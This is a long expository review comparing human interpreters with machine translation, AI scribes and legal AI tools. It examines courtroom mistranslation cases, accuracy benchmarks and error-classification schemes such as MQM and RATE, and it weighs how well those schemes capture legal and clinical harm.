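The trained interpreters did better on every measure of accuracy. They preserved 85% of the verbal signs of rapport, such as "please", "okay" and "don't worry", while the untrained bilinguals preserved 60%. Goodman-Delahunty expresses such gaps as effect sizes:

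d = difference between the two averages / standard deviation

The standard deviation was 16 percentage points, so d is 25 / 16, or about 1.56. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained interpreter did better than about 94% of the untrained ones. The gap was wider for errors and omissions, with a d of 1.98.

In one example, a detective says, "Can you please ask him what they found?" and the interpreter asks only, "What did they find?" Detectives use courtesy to get suspects to cooperate, so leaving it out may change what the suspect is willing to say. A rater in a clinic would probably ignore this omission, because no fact is missing.

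Only 57% of the untrained bilinguals thought their job was to be neutral and report everything, compared with 89% of the trained interpreters. Hale, Goodman-Delahunty and Martschuk (2020), in *Interactional management in a simulated police interview*, add that untrained participants failed to explain their role and left some utterances uninterpreted. The untrained participants did better with a two-page guide to rapport, but still worse than the trained interpreters.

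People who choose to train may be better at languages to begin with, so training may not explain the whole gap between interpreters and untrained bilinguals. Some other experiments found no gap. Goodman-Delahunty attributes the conflict partly to studies that ignored training or tested very few people, six in one case. The scoring probably matters too, because a fair summary scores well when a study counts only how many details get through.

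None of the seven criteria measures whether an error could have changed the outcome of a case. The experiment therefore shows that trained interpreters are more accurate, but not how many legally dangerous errors they prevent.

### When tone is evidence

A judge or jury must often decide whether a witness is telling the truth, and an interpreter can influence that decision without changing the facts in the testimony. In *The Bilingual Courtroom*, Berk-Seligson drew on more than 100 hours of recordings from American courts and on experiments in which mock jurors reacted to interpreted testimony. One of these studies, *The impact of politeness in witness testimony* (Berk-Seligson, 2002), examined reactions to testimony given in Spanish and interpreted into English.

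Interpreters often add politeness, for example by turning a witness's "No" into "No, sir". According to The Open University's summary of the mock-juror research, jurors took a more favourable view of witnesses who seemed to say "sir" or "ma'am". They also preferred witnesses whose testimony the interpreter had put into more formal English than the original Spanish.

Even an accurate interpreter may affect credibility. In *The effect of interpreting modes on witness credibility assessments*, Hale, Martschuk and colleagues showed 447 mock jurors different versions of a simulated trial in which the accused gave evidence. In some versions the interpreter waited for the accused to pause, and in others spoke almost simultaneously. According to Goodman-Delahunty's summary, the accused seemed more credible when the interpreter waited. Simultaneous interpreting made much the same impression as testimony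 without an interpreter. A machine that pauses before every answer might therefore also affect a jury, even if its translation is perfect.

Hesitation is the clearest example of a detail that matters in court but can usually be ignored in a clinic. Suppose a witness says, "I, er, I think it was him," and the interpreter says, "It was him." The interpreter has turned a doubtful identification into a firm one. *Specialised Experts in Court* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 50 Mandarin–English court interpreters, treats hedges, fillers and similar small words as part of the evidence. A doctor, by contrast, may be glad when an interpreter tidies up a rambling answer.

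The category of helpful alterations, which some clinic studies use, is also hard to apply in court. Patients and doctors usually want the same outcome, so a change can help both. In a trial, an interpreter who makes a witness sound clearer or more respectful helps one side and harms the other. A grader would have to count that as a distortion even if the witness was telling the truth.

Machines have particular difficulty conveying a witness's hesitation because the translation model in a cascade receives only text, without the pauses or trembling voice. If the recognition model also drops the "er", every later stage works from testimony that seems more confident than the witness was.

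### Consent through Google Translate

At about 3 a.m. on 21 September 2017, Kansas state trooper Ryan Wolting stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora for driving with a suspended registration. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English, and Wolting spoke no Spanish. Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen. Wolting learned that Cruz-Zamora came from El Paso and was going to see an uncle in Kansas City.

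Wolting testified that he then typed either "Can I search the car?" or "Can I search your car?" and pointed to his own eyes and to the car. He took the reply as a yes, searched the car, and found about 14 pounds (more than six kilograms) of methamphetamine and cocaine. In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the US District Court for the District of Kansas ruled that the prosecution could not use the drugs as evidence.

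Google Translate turns "Can I search the car?" into *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* But *buscar* usually means to look for something, and Google Translate translates the Spanish back into English as "Can I find the car?" Sara Gardner, a professional interpreter, testified that the Spanish was literally correct but was not the question Wolting had meant to ask. The car was right in front of them, so a driver could easily have wondered what the trooper wanted.

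American police can search a car without a warrant if the driver consents, but the government has to prove that the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given". By Gardner's count, Cruz-Zamora said nine times during the stop that he did not understand. Just before the supposed consent, Wolting asked Cruz-Zamora whether he understood, and he said no. Wolting typed something else, and Cruz-Zamora answered, "Ah, okay. Yeah, yeah. Go. Yes." The car's camera had recorded his answers, but there was no record of what Wolting had typed or what appeared on the screen, so the court could not tell what Cruz-Zamora had agreed to.

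The prosecution also argued that Wolting had acted in good faith. American courts sometimes admit evidence from an unlawful search if the officer reasonably relied on somebody else's mistake, and the prosecution said the mistake was Google's. It added that an officer who speaks no Spanish cannot check a live interpreter's accuracy either. That is a fair point, but Gardner and the other interpreter who testified both said Google Translate was suitable only for literal translation. The court thought an officer might reasonably use it to ask for a name or a destination, but not to ask for consent to a search that would otherwise be illegal.

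The court also relied on the fact that Wolting had better options. He admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable, but testified that he did not know one was available to him.

A year earlier, the same mistranslation had led to the opposite result in *United States v. Salas Antuna*, a Texas case that the Kansas court discusses. An officer used Google Translate to find the Spanish for his request and asked *Puedo buscar* while pointing to his eyes and the vehicle. The Texas court admitted the evidence. One important difference was that the officer had first asked in English, and the driver had responded by opening the boot. The seriousness of the error therefore depended on other evidence that the driver had understood.

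The consequences of the error also depended on the burden of proof. The government had to show that Cruz-Zamora had understood the question and could not, so the Kansas court did not have to find that he had misunderstood it. Under American consent law, doubt about the translation can be enough to invalidate a search. A rater who asks only whether a mistranslation probably misled someone would miss this.

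Google Translate may handle the sentence better today, but a better translation would not supply the missing record. Police who use a translation tool could save each question in both languages, along with the reply. A court could then check what the driver had read.

A second American case involved several translation errors. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a post on the interpreter's blog rpstranslations, describes a traffic stop in Pennsylvania in December 2018. The trooper and the driver, Vismani Canales Carmenates, passed a phone back and forth and spoke into Google Translate. It left some of the driver's long answers untranslated and turned another into nonsense about a bear and a suitcase. The trooper had professionally translated consent forms in his car but did not use them. A court excluded the evidence, and an appeal court upheld that decision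 in 2021.

### An arrest over a greeting

In both traffic stops, courts eventually corrected the damage. A mistranslation can also lead to an arrest before any court is involved. In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank posted a Facebook picture of himself beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic greeting that meant "good morning". Israeli police arrested him because they thought he had written "hurt them", as Magid (2017) reported in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*. A police spokeswoman confirmed the mistake.

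Facebook's automatic translation rendered a Palestinian man's "good morning" post as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. According to Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017), no officer who could read Arabic looked at the post before the arrest. rpstranslations points out that attackers had used bulldozers before, which made the false translation more believable. The police questioned the man for several hours and then released him.

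It is unclear how the software turned a greeting into a threat, and Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* calls the description of the mistake puzzling. The police could have prevented the arrest without knowing the cause by having an Arabic-speaking officer check the caption, which would have taken seconds.

This is one of the few cases of harm from machine translation in which both the wrong words and their effect are known. One case can't show how often such errors happen, but it illustrates a danger of using translation to search for threats. Suppose software translates a million harmless posts and turns only one in 100,000 into a threat. A search for threatening language would find ten innocent people. An error rate that is negligible for ordinary readers could be unacceptable for the police, because the search picks out the most damaging errors.

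### Machine interpreting in a moot court

Single cases cannot show how often machines make errors. In *AI, technology and the spoken word*, Braun and Singureanu (2026) tested a machine interpreting system in mock court hearings in English and Romanian, with law students and native speakers playing the roles. They gave the system 400 legal terms and the names of the people involved, but did not otherwise adapt it to the case.

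They scored its output with the NTR model, a method originally designed for live subtitling. A minor error costs 0.25 points, a standard error 0.5 and a serious error 1. The accuracy score is then:

accuracy = 100 × (number of words − points deducted) / number of words

The table gives the points deducted per 100 words. In simultaneous mode, the system translated while the speaker was still talking. In consecutive mode, it waited for the speaker to finish.

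| Type of error | Simultaneous, English to Romanian | Consecutive, English to Romanian | Consecutive, Romanian to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutions | 4.19 | 2.86 | 3.54 |
| Omissions | 0.18 | 3.77 | 7.55 |
| Additions | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Style and register | 1.11 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Grammar and correctness | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Total | 6.37 | 8.86 | 12.38 |
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 91.14% | 87.62% |

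The worst results were from Romanian into English. In an English court, a Romanian-speaking defendant's answers would be translated in this direction, so the system would have been least accurate with the defendant's evidence. Omissions account for about 60% of the points lost in that direction, but only 3% in simultaneous mode, where substitutions caused most of the loss. The same system can therefore cause very different kinds of harm in different parts of a trial.

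For comparison, Braun and Singureanu cite accuracy scores of about 98% for professional conference interpreters and 94% to 96% for people who produce live subtitles in another language. By those figures, the machine lost roughly three to seven times as many points per 100 words as the conference interpreters. But the human scores come from other studies with different speeches, languages and raters, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers' wider project includes human interpreters in the simulated hearings, which would allow a fairer comparison.

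An accuracy score in the eighties or nineties can also make a translation seem far better than it is. One English sentence explains that the defendant is presumed innocent "unless and until the evidence satisfies you" that he committed theft. The system's Romanian translation was roughly "not guilty than and until the evidence pleases you". The raters found three serious errors and four lesser ones, and deducted 4.5 points. Because the sentence has 33 words, its accuracy is still about 86%, but a defendant who heard the translation could not have worked out what the prosecution had to prove.

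Raters could reasonably disagree about one of the three serious errors, an informal "you" that does not clearly refer to the court, but replacing "proof" with "pleasure" is hard to excuse.

Automatic scores are even less reliable for judging legal danger. Braun and Singureanu ran several, including COMET, a model trained on human ratings to predict translation quality.

| What the speaker said | The machine's Romanian, translated back | COMET score |
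|---|---|---|
| "Thank you. You may read it." | "Thank you. Maybe you read it." | 92 |
| "What did the officer say or do when you woke up?" | "When did you wake up?" | 76 |
| "How did you come to be in possession of the bag?" | "Probably will come the in-between-thing, the possession of the bag, me." | 43 |
| "Can you tell the court whether you have children?" | "Children." | 40 |
| "Where had you been earlier that day?" | Nothing | 36 |

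COMET correctly gave the last three translations low scores. But a witness who hears nonsense or silence will probably ask for the question again. The translation of the second question is more dangerous because it sounds normal, and neither the witness nor the lawyer has any reason to query a fluent error like this. The witness might answer, "About seven," and the court would hear an evasive reply to a question about the police.

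### A court's own translation tool

Written translation gave better results in the Superior Court of Orange County, California. The court built a tool on Microsoft's Azure Translator, which Seattle Children's Hospital also used, and trained it on legal glossaries and the court's own forms and notices. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI-Assisted Translation in the Courts* reports how certified translators judged 113 sections between October 2024 and April 2025.

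| | Spanish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| No changes needed | 80% | 57% |
| Minor errors | 17% | 39% |
| Major errors | 3% | 4% |

With so few sections, the 3% and 4% represent only a handful of major errors, so the difference between them is not meaningful. The gap in minor errors is larger, yet the two languages had similar scores on BLEU, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases match a human translation: 66 for Spanish and 64 for Vietnamese.

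In Seattle, 41% of the machine's Vietnamese sections had an error that could affect care, about ten times Orange County's share of major errors. The court's specialized training may have helped, but the court also tested different texts (educational material and video scripts), and its reviewers may have meant something different by "major". The reviewers graded no human translations, so it is unclear whether certified translators would have had a lower rate of major errors than the machine's 3% or 4%.

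The next phase covers juvenile court reports, which typically exceed 100 pages. If a report had 100 sections and the rate stayed at 3%, it would contain three major errors on average. That may be acceptable in a draft for a translator to correct, but not in a report that a judge or a family uses to make decisions about a child. *Navigating AI in court translation*, guidance from the National Center for State Courts, calls regular review by certified translators and interpreters essential.

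### Machines at the clerk's window

Many courts have used machine translation without waiting for such tests. CRLA's *Language Access Advocates' Comments* (2026), a letter from legal-aid groups to California's judicial council, reports that at least 32 of the state's county courts used it outside the courtroom at some point between about 2020 and 2026, including at counters and clerks' windows.

Mistakes in these places can be serious, even though the places look low-risk and the alternative is often worse. The letter also describes a Spanish speaker in San Luis Obispo County who could not find out about her eviction case because the court had too few Spanish-speaking staff and its recorded telephone messages were only in English. But people go to the clerk's window to ask how long they have to file a reply. A tenant who hears "15 days" when the clerk said "five" could lose her home without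 seeing a judge, and she would have been better off knowing that she had not understood.

A bill in Wisconsin proposed letting courts use AI "in lieu of or in addition to a qualified interpreter", according to the American Translators Association's *Think AI Should Replace Interpreters?*. The association opposes replacing interpreters and has an obvious interest in the matter. In Britain, members of the House of Lords have urged the Ministry of Justice to look into AI for court interpreting, according to Slator's *Interpreting and language services in the courts Public Services Committee report*.

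Interpreter shortages are a real problem. Goodman-Delahunty cites Ministry of Justice figures showing that more than 2,600 trials were adjourned between 2011 and 2015 because of failures in the interpreting service. A fair comparison would have to count both these delays and undetected mistranslations, which can lead to unjust outcomes.

There is little evidence for that comparison. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reviewed evaluations of AI in the British justice system and found none that examined the effects on a person whose case AI had helped to sort, advise on or decide. Most of the evaluations measured efficiency and how well the tools performed their tasks. Braun and Singureanu call for research into how listeners receive AI interpreting, since people in court may judge it by its fluency.

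### Legal summaries

For legal summarization, there is a better comparison between machines and people. For the Vals Legal AI Report of February 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, gave the same tasks to four legal AI tools and a group of lawyers. The lawyers had two weeks and thought they were doing ordinary work for a client. One task was to summarize 20 documents, or parts of them. Law firms had listed 197 points that the summaries should contain.

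| | Required points included | Points missing, out of 197 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 50.3% | 98 |
| Vincent AI | 58.9% | 81 |
| Oliver | 62.4% | 74 |
| Harvey Assistant | 72.1% | 55 |
| CoCounsel | 77.2% | 45 |

All four tools included more of the required points than the lawyers, although Vincent AI's lead is small enough that it could be due to chance. In most of the clinical comparisons, by contrast, models left out more than doctors. Length may again partly explain the result, since Vals AI found that longer answers tended to score higher and that the lawyers wrote tersely in a related task.

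The scoring also favours long answers. A language model checked each summary for one required point at a time, and the score was the share of points present. An invented clause would apparently not have lowered the score, so the test measured omissions but not hallucinations. When asked in a separate task to list the changes in a contract, Harvey Assistant found the one real change but also reported many that did not exist, which is a serious nuisance for a lawyer who has to check them.

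The 197 points also counted equally. One summary explained that investment advisers must report suspicious transactions but left out the $5,000 threshold. It scored 75%, as it would have if the missing point had been trivial. In a question about ending a contract, the lawyers correctly said that a party could terminate for breach but, unlike all the AI tools, did not mention that the other side sometimes had time to fix the breach first. A client who relied on the lawyers' answer might terminate too early and be in breach as well.

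Vals AI had business ties with at least one of the companies it tested, and companies could withdraw a tool from any task before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from summarization after the report was written. The published scores may therefore be higher than those of legal AI tools in general, but withdrawals cannot explain why the lawyers missed half the required points.

### Legal research

People usually worry that a model used for legal research will invent a case. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested tools that search a legal database before they answer in *Hallucination-Free?*. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or the facts, or if it cited a source that did not support it. A real case that does not support the answer may be harder to catch than an invented one, because a lawyer has to read it rather than just look it up.

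Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of its answers, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in 33%, and GPT-4 without a legal database in 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, an earlier summary of the same study, adds that Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time.

The researchers ran the tests in May 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the tests used older versions of the products. The study also did not compare the tools with lawyers, who misread cases too, so a rate of 17% does not by itself show that a tool is worse than a person.

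A newer Vals AI study compared ChatGPT and three legal AI tools with lawyers from an American firm who had experience of legal research. All four AI products were more accurate than the lawyers and scored within four points of one another, as Legal Tech Monitor reported in *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The tests took place in July 2025, and at least one major company that took part kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025).

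Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* points out that most of the questions seem to have been direct ones with a single answer, so the results may not apply to open-ended problems. Still, for straightforward research, the evidence favours the machines over an unaided lawyer. A lawyer who receives the answer is also better placed to catch a mistake, because he can check a citation before filing it, whereas a defendant cannot check a translation into the only language he speaks.

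### A legal version of the consequence test

The clinical test asks about matters such as history and treatment, so a legal version would need different questions. The following list is a construction modelled on the clinical test, and nobody has yet tried it on real recordings. An error would count if it could alter at least one of these:

- whether someone knowingly agreed to something or gave up a right
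- what someone appears to say about an element of an offence, meaning a fact the prosecution must prove
- a date, place or sequence of events in an account that officials will check for consistency, such as an asylum claim
- how credible a speaker seems
- a deadline, a court date or an order that someone must obey

*¿Puedo buscar el auto?* would count under the first item. The garbled question about possession of the bag would count under the second, because whether the defendant stole the bag could depend on how he got it.

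The third item covers errors that would often be harmless in a clinic. If a patient says that a cough began on Thursday and the interpreter says Tuesday, the treatment will probably be the same. The same mistake about the day soldiers came may make an asylum seeker appear to contradict an earlier interview. Vague words can be dangerous too. Goodman-Delahunty mentions interpreters who used the Spanish word *robo* for juvenile shoplifting, armed robbery and grand larceny when officials asked asylum seekers about past convictions. Not all of these crimes would have excluded someone from asylum.

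Credibility is the broadest item, much like the parent's understanding in the clinical test. Almost any change of wording could make a witness sound slightly more or less honest, so a grader who counted all such changes would classify nearly every error as consequential. But leaving credibility out would mean missing the "No, sir" effect. The best solution is probably to report errors that affect only credibility separately, and to record whether each made the speaker seem more or less believable.

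Graders would also need to know who has the burden of proof. In Kansas, uncertainty about the translation helped Cruz-Zamora because the government had to prove his consent. An asylum seeker usually has to establish a claim, so the same uncertainty about the interpreting could count against them. A single severity score for a sentence would hide this difference.

The moot-court recordings would suit this test because their errors have already been graded. The NTR grades measure damage to the meaning, so lawyers could judge the same errors for legal consequences without seeing the grades. However, the lawyers might disagree with one another. Two federal courts considered almost the same mistranslation of a request to search a car, and one admitted the evidence while the other excluded it.

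## Fitting interpreting error categories to machine output

Researchers who test translation software have their own system for grading errors, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of European research projects between 2012 and 2018. An annotator compares the translation with the original, highlights each error and labels its type and severity. MQM lists many error types, and researchers choose the ones they need for each project. Many now use the error types and penalties that Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) set out in *Experts, Errors, and Context*.

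Three of their types, omission, addition and mistranslation, closely match the interpreting categories of omission, addition and substitution. Others cover grammar, terminology, awkward style and details such as date formats. Each error costs the translation points:

| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Minor error in punctuation | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Segment too garbled for separate errors to be marked | 25 |

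A segment is usually a sentence or a short passage. Annotators mark no more than five errors in each, so the worst possible score is 25.

### What "major" means

An error is major if it could confuse or mislead the reader, either because it changes the meaning significantly or because it appears in an important part of the text. Suppose a translated leaflet changes "Take one tablet a week" to "Take one tablet a day" and "The café closes at six" to "The café closes at nine". Both are major mistranslations, and each carries a five-point penalty. But the first could kill the patient if the tablet is methotrexate, an arthritis medicine.

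Many versions of MQM have a "critical" level for errors that are especially damaging in a particular setting. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because they were grading general text and thought annotators would disagree about which errors were critical. That made sense for news articles, but it removed the level a hospital would need most. They also chose the penalty for a major error, five, without regard to harm, because it let them rank translation systems consistently while still telling them apart.

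Restoring the critical level would not be enough. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) describes a version from the translation company Unbabel in which critical errors carry a ten-point penalty, but annotators still judge severity by the effect on accuracy, fluency and style. eBay's five-point rating scale, which Picinini and Castilho (2025) describe in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, comes closer to grading by consequences. Its worst grade covers translations that may have health, safety or legal implications. But it also covers gibberish and text in the wrong language, so a believable wrong dose gets the same grade as nonsense that a patient would ignore.

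### The RATE proposal

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) want to replace MQM with RATE, a scheme they present in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*. They object that even the core version of MQM has 36 subcategories, some of which overlap, and that two levels of severity are too few. They also find two levels too few in ESA, a simpler method from *Error Span Annotation* (2024) in which annotators mark errors as minor or major without naming a type. RATE has ten error types and five levels of severity. Annotators also score accuracy and fluency separately, from 1 to 100.

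Popov and colleagues tried RATE on 497 English passages, each with eight Russian translations, one of them by a person. They compared the results with existing annotations from WMT, an annual machine translation competition, and with annotations by their own staff.

| Annotators | Method | Median time per segment | Errors per segment | Major errors per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's annotators | ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 |
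| In-house bilingual staff | ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| Professional linguists | RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 |

The in-house staff used the same method as WMT's annotators and found five times as many errors. Who does the grading and how long they spend seem to matter more than the scheme they use.

The extra errors included serious ones. Major errors made up about a third of the errors WMT's annotators marked and 37% of those the linguists marked. A quick check can therefore miss serious errors as easily as small ones, which is a problem for any study that pays graders to work fast.

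In RATE's comparison, the two best machine translations scored higher than the human translation for accuracy (83.7 and 82.4 against 80.8), but the human translation was the most fluent. In the 2020 translations that Freitag and colleagues graded, every human translation scored better than every machine translation. However, RATE's comparison included only one human translation per passage, in one language pair.

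RATE's five levels measure damage to the text more finely, but they don't measure harm to the reader. The top level is for errors that severely affect meaning or readability, so the error in the café's closing time could still score as badly as the methotrexate error.

### Do models hallucinate in a third of translations?

In November 2026, Voss reported that language models "hallucinate in translation at rates between 33% and nearly 60%", under the headline *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients*. The figures are real, but the test behind them used only sentences that a model had already got wrong.

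Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba and Tianjin University, describe the test in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*. Four language models translated about 370,000 English texts into each of 11 languages, which gave around 16 million translations. Three models searched these for hallucinations, and professional linguists checked what they found. The researchers kept 5,435 confirmed hallucinations and had 17 models translate their English source texts. The lowest hallucination rate was 33%, and most models scored below 58%. One small model reached 84%, which is outside the range reported in the press.

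A teacher could build an exam in the same way, from questions that somebody in last year's class got wrong. Scores on it would help compare this year's pupils, but a score of 67% would not mean that a pupil gets a third of their schoolwork wrong.

The 5,435 hallucinations amount to about one in every 3,000 translations. That could be an underestimate, because the models used to find them may have missed some. Wu and colleagues also give rates for the full collection by text length. The highest was about 0.24%, for texts of fewer than 50 characters, which is less than a hundredth of the lowest figure in the headline. Even at that rate, if a discharge sheet had 20 short sentences, about one sheet in 20 would contain a hallucination.

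Wu and colleagues also define hallucination broadly, including text in the wrong language, untranslated text and endless repetition. About two-thirds of the hallucinations from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were in the wrong language, such as Chinese instead of Japanese. A patient would usually notice the wrong language, but an invented detail is harder to spot. In one example, "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" became a Chinese sentence about buying the box on Tmall, an online shop.

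However, the test does not count omissions or ordinary mistranslations, so 0.24% is not an overall error rate. All 11 languages are well documented and the texts were not medical, so we cannot infer from the results how often a model would invent something in a Somali discharge sheet. *HAT* (2026), a newer collection, could help with some other languages. Chatterjee, Li and colleagues had professional translators mark hallucinations in its 350,959 samples from 38 language pairs. How well it can estimate everyday rates depends on how closely the samples resemble everyday text.

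### The five categories in machine output

Omission is the easiest interpreting category to apply to machine output. In one example from *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, a study of draft medical notes, the record of an ear examination left out which ear was examined. The category covers this error unchanged.

An addition by a model is a hallucination. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026), who work for the translation software company Language Weaver, describe an English sentence that warned about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program". The Dutch translation replaced "its" with "North Korea's". The guess may well be right, but the English sentence names no country. Such errors are hard to catch automatically. One check they tried flags two or three words in a row with no counterpart in the original, so it would miss a single added word,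 even "not".

Some additions help, such as when a model spells out an acronym. The 2003 interpreting study did not count explanations of jargon as errors, and it seems fair to exempt a model's explanations too, as long as they are correct.

Hallucination is a broader term than addition, though. A wrong dose in a note counts as a hallucination because the source doesn't support it, but the error is a substitution because it replaces something the doctor said. An evaluator who wants to compare models with interpreters should therefore count invented statements separately from distorted ones, as the San Francisco researchers did with discharge summaries.

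*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports some alarming substitutions by a scribe that worked from video of simulated medication histories. The scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies, and a combination of dutasteride and tamsulosin as solifenacin and tamsulosin. Dutasteride shrinks the prostate, while solifenacin calms an overactive bladder and can make it harder to urinate, so the second mistake could matter to a man with an enlarged prostate.

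Editorialization needs a new definition for machine output. Coders normally look for the interpreter's own opinion, but nobody can say whether a model has one. Coders can still look for advice, opinions or inferences that the speaker did not express. When someone used a swear word to complain about a file that wouldn't open, one model in Vasileva and Sim's collection apologized for not translating the complaint and offered to help with a politer version. In a clinic, a patient may swear to convey how strong the pain is.

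A reader can at least tell that such an apology did not come from the patient. An inference written as fact is more dangerous. If a patient says, "My chest feels tight on the stairs," and the note reads "angina on exertion", the next doctor may think someone has made a diagnosis. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis*, a study of software that takes medical histories, categorizes this error as "semantic overinterpretation", meaning a stronger clinical conclusion than the information supports.

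False fluency corresponds to wrong terms in machine output. Portuguese has different words for the wall of a room, the wall around a property and the wall of a fortress. One system that Picinini and Castilho tested used all three for the Great Wall of China in a single passage. Models also sometimes produce words that don't exist, as the Seattle system did for "limping".

### Fluent errors

False fluency fits machine output less well than human speech, because it describes someone who speaks a language badly. A doctor who says *embarazada* ("pregnant") for "embarrassed" probably makes other mistakes too, and the patient learns to be careful. A model can give the wrong dose in a grammatically perfect sentence, so the patient gets no such warning.

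Picinini and Castilho's results seem to contradict this. They had four professional translators mark errors in translations from English into Brazilian Portuguese, first without the English and a week later with it. The researchers then judged that a reader could have spotted 325 of the 333 errors (98%) from the Portuguese alone.

That figure shows what a careful professional might notice, not what a patient would. The researchers decided afterwards which errors were detectable, and the texts were travel reviews and customer help pages, where a mistranslation often clashes with the sentences around it. A mistranslated instruction such as "Take one tablet a day" doesn't clash with anything. Ordinary readers also do much worse. The museum visitors in Washington who knew no Spanish failed to notice any type of error.

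A grader could record each error's category and, separately, whether a reader would be likely to notice the error. A wrong dose would then be a substitution in either clumsy or fluent language, but it would count as hidden only in fluent language.

### Errors that have no category

Some machine errors don't fit any of the five types well. The examples in the table are invented.

| Error | Example | Why it is hard to classify |
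|---|---|---|
| Wrong speaker | A mother mentions her own penicillin allergy, and the note lists it as her son's | Somebody did say it |
| Outdated statement | "I take ten milligrams. No, sorry, twenty." The note gives ten | The patient did say ten |
| Denial of a symptom nobody asked about | The note reads "denies chest pain" after a visit in which chest pain never came up | It is an addition, but it also hides a question that someone still needs to ask |
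| Contradiction | A discharge sheet tells the patient to stop aspirin on one page and to continue it on another | Each line may match something in the record |
| No translation | The model repeats a word endlessly or answers in the wrong language | Calling it one large omission hides what went wrong |

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of ambient scribes, tells doctors to look for faults that include statements attributed to the wrong speaker and outdated statements. Interpreters can make both mistakes, but the listener in an interpreted visit can usually see who is talking and hear when a statement is corrected, which someone reading the note cannot do.

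A coder could fit most of these errors into the five types, for example by treating a statement attributed to the wrong speaker as a substitution of one person for another. But errors of the same type may then need different fixes. Better speaker identification might fix an allergy attributed to the wrong person, while a mistranslated allergy needs a better translation model.

When Rabotin and colleagues tested AI scribes, they found it hard to classify errors where the note said a patient denied a symptom nobody had asked about, and they called for clearer categories. Graders could give each error two labels, one for what is wrong with the text and one for the stage at which the error occurred.

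### When simplification is an error

Interpreters can leave things out without making an error. *Comparing Human and AI-Assisted Evaluation of Interpreting Performance* (Korybski, Broś and Szupica-Pyrzanowska, 2026) lists condensing and omission among the legitimate strategies of simultaneous interpreters. A summary is supposed to leave things out.

*Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of AI discharge instructions, counts missing information as an omission only if it is clinically important and the patient needs it for safe and effective care. Under this definition, changing "myocardial infarction" to "heart attack" is not an error, but changing "two tablets every six hours, no more than eight a day" to "take tablets when you need them" is, because the patient no longer knows the limit.

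*Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the plan for a study of simplified discharge documents, treats both "overcomplex terminology" and "unsafe oversimplifications" as errors. That seems right, since a patient can misunderstand a text that is too technical or too vague.

Counting only the omissions that matter has the drawback of building a judgement of severity into the count. Nearly every counted omission is then consequential by definition, whereas hallucinations are counted even when they are harmless.

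A better method would be to list, before anyone sees a summary, the facts its reader needs, as the law firms did for the Vals AI test. Graders could count every missing fact, then judge how serious each omission is. The next doctor and the patient would need separate lists, because a doctor may want the exact result of a kidney test while the patient only needs to know which painkillers to avoid. At least two clinicians should agree on each list, because specialists often disagree about what a summary should include.

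### Uses of similar categories so far

Several teams have graded AI tools with categories much like the interpreting ones. *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* (Hose, Handley and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors first by whether they arise in a system's input or its output, and then by type. The team tried this on chatbot answers to 27 medical questions from patients and found 45 errors, of which 42% were omissions and about a quarter had high clinical significance. An ambient scribe made 66 errors in 11 simulated visits, of which 83% were omissions. None of the 66 had high significance.

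*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* compares two scribes on 44 draft notes, using four types of error. "Wrong output" is close to substitution.

| Type of error | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 55 | 33 |
| Addition | 3 | 7 |
| Wrong output | 4 | 6 |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 4 | 15 |
| Total | 66 | 61 |

The two products made nearly the same number of errors, but the errors differed in the harm they could cause. Product A mostly left things out, while a quarter of product B's errors were correct text in the wrong place. A hospital that compared only the totals would miss this difference. Product A's 66 errors and 83% share of omissions match the scribe's figures in the study by Hose and colleagues, so the two papers probably describe some of the same notes and should not count as independent evidence.

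Some tools make more wrong entries than omissions. In *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, a tool filled in a checklist as surgical teams handed patients over to intensive care. It made 18 errors in five notes, most often wrong output. The video scribe that recorded the prawn allergy made 36 wrong entries and ten omissions among 2,160 items. Both tools had a set list of items to fill in, and having a space for each item may make omissions less likely but wrong entries more likely.

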